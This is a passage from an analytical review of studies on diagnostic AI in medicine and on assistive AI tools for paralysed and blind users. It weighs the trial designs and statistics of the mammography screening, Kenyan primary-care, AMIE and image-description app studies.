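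Some of the same researchers then changed the system instead of the doctors. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on the same cases with 70 American physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. The researchers left GPT-4 itself unchanged but wrote detailed instructions for how it should work with a doctor. One group of physicians pasted in the case and read the model's opinion before forming their own. The other group wrote down their answers first, then pasted them in with the case. In both groups, the system could produce a table showing where doctor and model agreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

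Physicians scored 85% when the model assessed the case first, 82% when they assessed it first, and 75% with the usual resources. The model alone scored a median of 90% and a mean of 87%, not significantly different from the scores of physicians who used it. Scores are percentages of 19 possible points, given for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps. They are not the percentage of patients who would have been diagnosed correctly.

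The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the model's opinion, so their seven-point gain includes any benefit of looking at the case again. Looking again can't explain the ten-point advantage of the other group, who had the model from the start. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the model's second opinion improved the score in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%.

The model was also less independent than a second opinion should be. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them first, despite instructions to disregard the doctor's view, and 3% of the time when it was not. A physician may take this agreement as confirmation when the model has partly repeated what the physician wrote.

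Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 result to the customised system. This is plausible because the cases and the scoring were the same and the model's own score had not risen. But nobody randomised doctors between the two studies, and the later group had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier study. A member of the research team also showed the later group how to paste in the whole case.

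The largest gain was among medical students. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 students in Marburg, Germany, three cases of rheumatic disease. Half could use books and websites, and the other half could also use GPT-4o after a first attempt without it. The students with GPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others. They also did better than the model alone, which scored 71.6%.

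Those averages hide a sharp difference between the cases, which is clearer in counts of correct answers worked out from the published percentages.

| | Students without the model | Model alone | Students with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis (34 answers) | 19 | 6 | 18 |
| The other two diseases (68 answers) | 14 | 67 | 61 |
| All (102 answers) | 33 | 73 | 79 |

The model was almost always right on two of the diseases, and students who used it did slightly worse than the model alone. Students did better than the model overall only because of the arthritis case, where the model was usually wrong. Even in that case, consulting it made their answers worse, as 25 of the 34 students in the group had the right answer beforehand and only 18 did afterwards. The model had mostly suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a childhood disease, for a 20-year-old woman who had been ill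 for four months. Only one student in the group had thought of that diagnosis before using the model, but 13 chose it afterwards. Two students asked the model about the age limit for the disease and kept their correct answer.

The claim that students and the model did better together than apart is therefore rather fragile. There were three cases, and a different third case could have reversed the result. The improvement over the control group is much more secure because it was so large. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 29 of the 34 students with the model put the right diagnosis first, compared with none of the 34 without it.

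### The objection that the models were old

The Oxford study tested models that OpenAI, Meta and Cohere released in 2024. By December 2026, OpenAI's best public model was GPT-6.2 Astra, so the Oxford result may not apply to current chatbots.

The objection is fairly strong for the level of care. A participant who had always followed the models' own choices would still have been wrong in 44% of cases, so a better model could help a lot. The objection is weaker for naming conditions, because the models already did this correctly 95% of the time when they had the full text, and even a perfect model could improve on that by only about five points. To help users more with this, a newer model would have to be better at getting the facts from people and at explaining which of its suggestions to take seriously.

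Newer models seem less sensitive to how patients express themselves. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) found that a patient's style of speaking did not change the diagnosis in 115,200 requests to eight models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Two people who describe the same headache in different words may be less likely to get opposite advice than they were in 2024. But each request included a history of the illness, so the result doesn't show what happens when a patient leaves out an important symptom. The models that Hua and colleagues tested usually failed to ask for missing information when they should have.

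Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford experiment with a current model. The closest candidate is a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It enrolled 6,360 adults, each of whom judged one of 48 cases before and after using either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers also gave the cases to 33 physicians and four models. The university lists the trial as completed on July 1, 2025, but no results appear to have been published.

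When they do, two of its exclusion rules will deserve attention. The researchers excluded anyone who answered "don't know", although that is an ordinary outcome for someone with puzzling symptoms. They also excluded people who finished in under three minutes in the search group or under six in the DeepSeek group. If the longer limit removed more careless participants, DeepSeek would look better than it should. But each person gave an answer before using any tool, which the Oxford participants did not, so the trial can show whether a chatbot makes people's answers worse than they were on their own.

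Other recent work with newer models studies trained users. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 scenarios and could revise them after seeing advice from Gemini 3 Flash. The physicians received the advice ready-made, so the study can't test whether a patient would have given the model enough information to produce it.

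### Expertise, interface, case difficulty or model

The experiments used different measures, so their percentages are comparable only within a row.

| | Users | Who entered the case | Measure | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | UK adults | Participants, as they saw fit | Any relevant condition | A little under 50% | Under 34.5% |
| Kopka and colleagues (ChatGPT) | German adults | Researchers, in full | Right level of care | 54.8% | 54.2% |
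| Everett and colleagues | Physicians | Participants, in full | Points for reasoning | 75% | 82% and 85% |
| Roemer and colleagues | Medical students | Participants, in full, with a set prompt | Correct first diagnosis | 32.4% | 77.5% |

The choice of model explains little of the contrast between these results. GPT-4o was one of the models in the Oxford experiment and the only one in Marburg, and its users did worse than the control group in Oxford but far better than the control group in Marburg. Within the Oxford experiment, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in conversation slightly more often than the other two models, yet its users' answers contained the fewest relevant conditions.

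Medical expertise may explain the difference, but the trained users also entered the complete case, and in Marburg a supervisor made them do it again if they had left something out. The Oxford participants had to decide for themselves what to type. Nobody has given physicians and the public the same cases under the same instructions, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference is due to medical knowledge. Knowledge alone is not enough, since the physicians in the 2024 study by Goh and colleagues gained nothing significant from GPT-4. It probably helps most in choosing between a model's suggestions, which the Oxford participants did hardly better than chance, but it didn't stop the students who gave up a correct diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis.

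The difficulty of the cases probably explains much of the variation in the gains. A tool can help most when people would otherwise fail, as the students did with the rare inflammation of the blood vessels. The Oxford scenarios described common conditions with symptoms that many people know or can look up, which made it harder to do better than the control group. Bean and colleagues accept that the results might differ for rare diseases. But difficulty does not explain why people with a chatbot did worse than people with a search engine on the same scenarios.

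The interface, meaning how the system collects the facts and presents its answer, seems the best single explanation for the gap between a model's accuracy and its users' accuracy. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that varied only how the chatbot conducted the conversation. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app in the United States to discuss their own symptoms with one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead, as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible causes, and their lists were on average about 28% more accurate than those from the user-led version. It made no significant difference whether the chatbot used a doctor's standard questions or chose its own.

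The participants described their own symptoms, which makes the study more realistic than any experiment with written cases. But the accuracy figures cover only the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other provider. Some of them already had that diagnosis when they talked to the chatbot, which may have helped them describe the illness. The researchers scored the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses and not what the person did next, so the study shows how to get better information into a model but not that users make better decisions.

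That second step matters at least as much. Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford result largely to people giving incomplete or misleading information, but more accuracy was lost in that study after the model had named a relevant condition than before. The German experiment also supports this, because participants gained nothing from ChatGPT's replies even though the researchers had entered every detail. They did gain from Ada, but its layout and advice both differed from ChatGPT's, so the experiment can't show whether a clearer answer or a better one helped them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Google's earlier work on chatbots that ask for context, doesn't settle the matter either, because its randomised study of 130 people compared which chatbot they preferred and how the conversations differed.

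A more direct test is under way in Pakistan. In July 2026 researchers began recruiting 220 adults for Lahore University of Management Sciences' trial *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*. All participants will have GPT-4o and web search. Half will use a version of GPT-4o that collects the patient's history before suggesting anything, then lists the possible conditions, how likely each one is, and what level of care to seek. Both groups use the same model, so if this half does better, the interface will be the cause. The trial can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the clearer answer, because it changes both at once. The researchers expect to finish in July 2027.

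## Diagnostic AI tried in working clinics and screening programmes

Studies in working clinics can show what happens when the patient is really ill and the clinician has other people waiting, which experiments with written cases can't. Clinic studies take longer, though, and researchers have less control over them. The four settings below differ in who uses the AI, who checks it and what researchers compared it with.

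| Setting | Intended user | Human check | Comparator | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening in Sweden | Radiologists | One or two radiologists read every mammogram | Two radiologists without AI | Cancers that appear between screening rounds |
| Primary care in Kenya (two studies) | Clinical officers | The clinical officer makes every decision | Colleagues without the tool | Errors in the notes; treatment failure within 14 days |
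| Urgent appointments in Boston | Patients, and the clinicians they are about to see | A physician watches each chat live | The clinicians who saw the same patients | Chats stopped for safety; quality of the conversation |
| Colonoscopy in Poland | Specialists who perform colonoscopies | The specialist decides what to remove | The same clinics before they had AI | How often specialists found growths without AI |

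### Who read the mammograms in MASAI

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether, with AI support, one radiologist would safely be enough for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists.

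*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a program called Transpara gave each woman's mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of mammograms got each score. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to finish their own reading before turning the marks on. They were also told to call back the women in the riskiest 1% for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

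A radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the trial did not test software working alone. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, so even their first reading was not independent of the AI. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
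| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false positives and 44% fewer readings. Among women called back, 30% had cancer in the AI group, compared with 26% in the control group.

### Why interval cancers are better evidence

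Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help women. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and a woman who has surgery for one of these is worse off for having been screened. A program could achieve a high detection rate by finding many of these harmless cancers. After MASAI's interim results in 2023, one expert told the Science Media Centre that a breakdown of the cancers by grade and type could ease fears of such overdiagnosis.

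Hernström and colleagues reported that 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive, mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of those were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. This makes overdiagnosis a less likely explanation for most of the difference, but it can't show how many of these women would have become ill.

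The rate of interval cancers is better evidence of whether AI finds dangerous cancers earlier. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, usually because the woman has noticed symptoms. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, a paper on another screening trial, reports that they make up around 30% of cancers in screened women and are aggressive, with a relatively poor prognosis. The rate should fall if AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, but would not change if it finds only harmless ones. MASAI's senior author, Kristina Lång, told Live Science that the rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality", but MASAI has not reported data on deaths.

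*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 82 cancers against 93. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, which it narrowly did. It didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported the 12% as an established reduction. A trial would need more than a million women to reliably detect a true reduction of that size.

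The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. But the researchers calculated it by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, so overdiagnosis would raise it too. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, and all 76 of its additional cancers had been harmless, its sensitivity would still have risen to 78% without benefiting anyone.

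Altogether, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal. The difference of 65 is probably due to a mixture of earlier detection, overdiagnosis and chance. If earlier detection explains most of it, the control group should have more cancers than the AI group at the next screening round.

Reading mammograms more accurately can prevent only some interval cancers, because others are not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw nothing abnormal in 69% of cases.

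Newer software may not help much with interval cancers either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. An upgrade can therefore improve results on cancers that screening already finds without reducing interval cancers, the outcome that matters more to women.

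The Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez told Science Media Centre Spain for *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists of moderate to high experience. Still, even if AI doesn't reduce interval cancers, a health service that is short of radiologists has a good reason to adopt this procedure, because the results would probably be about as good or better, with 44% fewer readings.

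### An AI check on clinicians' notes in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training plus a one-year internship and often can't ask a senior doctor for advice. In 2024 the company gave these officers AI Consult, a tool that sent the visit notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returned suggestions when the officer pressed a button.

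Penda itself checked 100 of the tool's responses and found none unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%) of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. At that rate, the chance of finding no potentially harmful advice in 100 responses would be about 1 in 3,000, so Penda's reviewers probably applied a more lenient standard.

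Clinical officers caught fewer than half of these mistakes, adopting the harmful advice fully or partly in 67 of the 115 cases. The panel also had safety concerns about 547 of the officers' original notes, and the tool reduced the risk in only 118 cases. In most visits the officer changed nothing after reading the tool's response. Some errors came from local shorthand. For example, the model misinterpreted "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

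Penda redesigned the tool so that officers did not have to ask for help. Whenever an officer finished a section of the notes, GPT-4o reviewed it in the background and returned a green signal for no concern, yellow for optional advice or red for a serious problem. Officers had to acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but they could still reject the advice.

Penda then randomly gave the new version to half of its clinical officers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups over nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. A group of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They rated each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error.

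| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began | Approximate share of visits with an error after coaching began, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% | 28% and 19% |
| Tests ordered | 14% | 10% | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 57% and 49% |

The last column, calculated from the published reductions, shows that the tool did not prevent most errors. It still prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18.

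Staff training seems to have mattered a great deal. In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Officers with the tool left red warnings unresolved almost as often as colleagues whose software ran without showing them the warnings. Penda then had respected colleagues at each clinic explain the tool, told officers how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers, and coached them to write notes before the patient went to collect medicine. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group. Penda had also made the software faster by then, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from coaching. A clinic that installs the same software without the coaching or the speed improvements would probably see less benefit.

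When two physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29). Random disagreement mostly makes a real difference harder to detect, so it doesn't explain the result. A bigger problem is that the physicians saw only the written notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, and the physicians may have mistaken fuller notes for better care. OpenAI also funded the study, chose the physician raters and took part in the analysis.

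Patients didn't report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with AI support said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, since those who the raters thought had received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%).

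### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), began four days after the first ended and measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and serious mistakes such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each reported case without knowing which group the officer was in.

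Treatment failed for 102 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 (2.0%) in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. For example, one clinic contributed 585 patients to the control group and only 90 to the AI group. The trial found no significant benefit, and its estimate of a possible benefit depends heavily on the statistical model.

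The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that officers can ignore. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Many officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult before, and if they had learned from it, that would have reduced the difference between the groups.

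As in the first study, physicians gave higher ratings to the notes of officers who had the tool. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. At least two explanations could reconcile this with the main result. The tool may improve what officers write more than what they do, or it may prevent real mistakes that rarely make a difference within two weeks, since most people with a cough or a fever get better anyway.

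One case supports the second explanation. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a baby's heart murmur she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. If she had sent the child home, a 14-day follow-up might well have recorded no failure.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, so more coaching might have produced a larger effect.

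The tool may also save money, apart from any effect on treatment failure. Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower in the AI group. But the researchers chose that comparison after the trial, and it leaves out the cost of building the tool and training staff.

### AMIE with patients in Boston

Unlike AI Consult, which advises clinicians, Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) interviews patients directly. In Google's earlier studies, actors played the patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with real patients at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital.

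One hundred adults with an urgent appointment typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days beforehand. AMIE then suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss at the visit, and the clinic sent the conversation to the clinician. A physician watched every chat through a shared screen, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards.

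The physicians never had to stop a chat, though in three cases they added a question or a correction. Zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also unlikely to be in great danger, because clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care. The study therefore can't show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency, a task ChatGPT Health did badly on in some written cases. The study also left out pregnant patients and those with mental health problems.

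To assess accuracy, physicians reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had attended, eight weeks after their appointments, and decided on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 88 patients (90%). It was among AMIE's first three suggestions in 75% of cases and came first in 56%.

This was a better reference standard than an expert's opinion of a written case, because the researchers could see how the illness developed. But it was not fully independent of AMIE. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, and the clinician who made it had usually been able to read AMIE's suggestions first. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients than for those with a test-confirmed diagnosis, although the difference was not significant.

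Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians' about equally, and found no significant difference in the safety of their treatment plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had more information than AMIE, because they could examine the patient and read the medical record as well as the AMIE chat. The researchers also cut the longer list of diagnoses to the length of the shorter one, which put AMIE at a disadvantage because its list was usually longer.

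Clinicians who had been able to read the conversation said in 33 of 44 surveys that it had helped them prepare. The study had no comparison group of patients who went to their appointment without talking to AMIE, so nobody knows whether it led to better diagnoses or shorter visits. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and Brodeur and colleagues describe it as a test of feasibility. The results support a larger trial with a physician on hand much more strongly than offering AMIE to patients unsupervised.

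### Whether clinicians lose skill

The first Penda study found signs that officers were learning from the tool rather than coming to depend on it. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who saw the warnings, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who didn't. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that officers learned to avoid common mistakes, though the officers may also have learned what to write in the notes to avoid a red response. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would last without the tool, and Agweyu and colleagues warn in the later trial that long reliance on it could erode skills.

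During a colonoscopy, software can highlight possible growths on screen while the doctor moves a camera through the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, names colonoscopy and breast screening as the fields with the strongest evidence of benefit. Colonoscopy also provides the best-known evidence of lost skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors who had become used to such software performed without it.

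Four Polish clinics had introduced AI software but still performed some colonoscopies without it. Researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

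The study did not randomly assign doctors to regular AI use, so something else may have changed at the same time. Critics pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried, and the patients may have differed too. Three months also seems short for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, although it may be long enough to get used to waiting for the software to point something out.

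The fall is large enough to take seriously, but the study can't show that AI caused it. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use the software for a year and others to work without it, then compare how both groups perform without it on similar patients. Until someone does this, a clinic could schedule regular sessions without AI and track its detection rates. These sessions would also prepare staff for days when the software fails.

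## Assistive tools observed in daily life

Someone who relies on an assistive tool may use it for hours every day, so a study with only a few participants can record thousands of real uses. Such a study can show in detail how well the tool works for those participants, but it is much weaker evidence of how well it would work for anyone else.

### A speech implant used at home

The longest record comes from one man with ALS, who is paralysed and has severe dysarthria. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how he used a brain implant to speak at home for nearly two years. A summary by the US National Institutes of Health, *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026), names him as Casey Harrell.

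In the summer of 2023 surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of Harrell's brain that controls the muscles of speech. The system turns their signals into words in five steps:

1. Harrell tries to speak, and the electrodes record the activity of nearby neurons.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely it is that he is attempting each of the 39 sounds of American English, or none.
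3. Language software finds the most likely words for those sounds in a vocabulary of 125,000 and shows them on a screen.
4. When he stops, a large language model helps to choose between candidate sentences. With the latest version, the final text typically appears after 1.8 seconds, or about 5 seconds if the sentence has 20 words or more.
5. A synthetic voice that resembles his own from before the illness can read the sentence aloud.

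Because the software selects likely sequences of words, its mistakes tend to be real words in a plausible order. For example, Harrell rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only "mostly correct".

For the first 280 days, a researcher had to connect the equipment, and Harrell used it for an average of 3.7 hours a day. After that, his carers could connect it in about 20 minutes, and his average use rose to 9.5 hours a day. He used the system for more than 3,800 hours. Judging by those averages, all but about 300 of those hours came after his carers took over. He talked to his family, sent emails and kept a full-time job.

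He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. Before that, he had managed about 7 words a minute through an expert interpreter and 6 with a head-controlled mouse. But 56 words a minute is still little more than a third of the speed of ordinary speech. According to the workshop forecast that Nordmann criticised, implants would approach the speed of ordinary speech by 2020.

### Three accuracy figures for one system

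Card and colleagues report that Harrell rated 92% of his sentences at least mostly correct. NIH reports that he rated 79% correct or mostly correct and could fix 13%. Both accounts are based on the same ratings.

| Harrell's rating | Share of sentences | Counted in the 92% | Counted in the 79% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong at first, then corrected by him | 12.9% | Yes | No |
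| Mostly correct | 26.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Incorrect | 7.7% | No | No |

The 92% measures the combined performance of Harrell and the system, including his corrections. The 79% slightly understates how well the system did alone. When Harrell corrected a sentence, he changed an average of 1.3 words out of about 10.5, so many of those sentences were probably mostly correct already. The system's own score would then lie between the two figures.

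The paper also reports word accuracy of more than 99% when Harrell repeated sentences shown on a screen. He reached this while voicing his attempts, at about 31 words a minute. In daily life he came to prefer moving his face silently, which was faster and less tiring. Silent speech was 96.5% accurate in the same test, at about 50 words a minute.

The difference between 99% and 96.5% word accuracy is larger when measured in whole sentences. Harrell's sentences averaged about 11 words, so if errors were independent, about 90% of them would be perfect at 99% accuracy and about 68% at 96.5%. In daily use, 53% were correct at once. His habit of running several sentences together probably explains part of the remaining gap, and for most of the period he had an older version of the software. Card and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy in free conversation was not consistently as high as with set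 sentences.

### What one participant can establish

The implant has been shown to work for Harrell, because he used it successfully in his own home to say things he wanted to say. The study had no control group, but it hardly needed one to show that the implant made the difference, because ALS does not improve by itself and his speed of communication rose about eightfold.

One participant can't show how often the implant would work for other people. Harrell also had unusual support from engineers, who kept improving the software while he used it, and from trained carers, who set it up each day. Wires run from his head to a cart of computers too bulky to leave the house. Card and colleagues did not systematically measure fatigue, and they don't know whether the results would hold for people with other conditions or with electrodes elsewhere in the brain.

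Harrell selected large squares on a screen about 50% faster with an ordinary eye tracker than with the cursor he controlled through his implant. For small squares, the implant was more than three times as fast as the eye tracker. He used his eyes for the system's large buttons and the implant's cursor for his own computer. Someone who needs only a few large buttons may therefore gain little from a brain implant.

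### Two weeks of questions about photographs

Harrell could rate each sentence because he knew what he had meant to say, but blind people who ask about a photograph usually can't rate the answer. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the researchers rated the answers instead. In late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people each spent two weeks using an app that the team had built on GPT-4o and modelled on Seeing AI. Participants took a photograph, heard a one-sentence description and could then ask questions. A Paralympic athlete on a treadmill used the app to check on her guide dog, and a potter asked how his sculptures would look to a sighted person.

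The study produced 551 diary entries. The descriptions scored an average of 2.9 out of 3, up from 1.96 in the same team's earlier study with an older captioning model, and 92% contained nothing false. But the app did much worse on the 549 follow-up questions that were answerable from the photographs.

| What the app did | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 311 | 56.6% |
| Gave a true but incomplete answer | 35 | 6.4% |
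| Gave a partly false answer | 43 | 7.8% |
| Gave an entirely false answer | 79 | 14.4% |
| Declined to answer | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question or failed technically | 22 | 4.0% |

The two kinds of false answer total 122, which is 22.2% of the questions and 26% of the 468 answers people received.

Much of the contrast with the descriptions is probably due to how the researchers scored them. They took off points for false statements but not for omissions, and a single sentence makes few claims that could be false. "A box of pasta" would get full marks, but if the user then asks for the cooking time, the app has to read small print.

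Reading was the most common request and had the most errors. Of 156 questions about text or graphics, 64 got an entirely true answer and 54 (34.6%) got one that was at least partly false, so nearly half of the answers people received contained something false.

The app also declined to answer, mostly when it treated the content as sensitive. When text was unreadable, it still gave a confident-sounding answer, even though someone trying to read a medicine label needs to know when the app can't read it.

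If errors were independent, a person who asked five questions would have a 71.5% chance of getting at least one false answer (1 − 0.778⁵), or 88% if all five were about text. Errors aren't fully independent, because one blurred photograph can spoil several answers in a row. If all five answers were always right or wrong together, the chance would be 22%, the same as for a single question. Most conversations were also shorter than five questions. Whether or not errors were independent, the 20 people received 122 false answers in two weeks, an average of about six each.

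Participants nevertheless rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5, and gave one of the two lowest ratings in only 26 of 446 entries. They typically gave low ratings when they immediately found out that an answer was wrong. When one man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese, the app told him there was none, but a friend nearby could see it. Without the friend, the entry would probably have looked like a success. Another participant gradually stopped checking answers because the app had so often seemed right.

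These error rates are for GPT-4o in 2024, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes with the same photographs. The participants were all experienced users of such apps, so beginners might do worse. The researchers also told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone, which may have kept some of the riskiest questions out of the diaries.

### When users judge success themselves

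A second diary study, *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), collected 363 uses of the commercial product Be My AI from 11 blind people over ten days. Participants reported that between 79% and 85% of these uses succeeded. This figure is not comparable with the 57% of fully correct answers in the other study, because it counts whole tasks and depends on whether users noticed errors. Some participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs because they had no easy way to check them.

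When the app failed, the needed information was often unreadable or missing from the photograph. Taking more photographs solved about two thirds of these cases. One woman took three pictures of a razor's packaging without capturing the instructions, then gave up.

Successful uses could also be slow. Participants typically entered about 10 words per conversation and received about 160, which takes roughly a minute to hear at an ordinary speaking rate. Be My AI described the whole picture before users could ask a question, so someone looking for keys first had to hear about the rest of the room. One woman needed ten rounds of conversation to find the ranch dressing in her refrigerator. People may accept such delays at home, and 85% of the recorded uses took place when the participant was not in a hurry. The study therefore provides little evidence about using the app at a busy airport or during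 a meeting.

### Live video

With live video, users don't have to take a photograph and wait for each answer. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT's video mode, which OpenAI had released in December 2024, with eight blind and low-vision people. The test was further from daily life than the diary studies, because the researchers set the tasks and accompanied each participant for two hours. At the time, the mode was too expensive, and too limited in daily use, for most people to have made it part of their routine.

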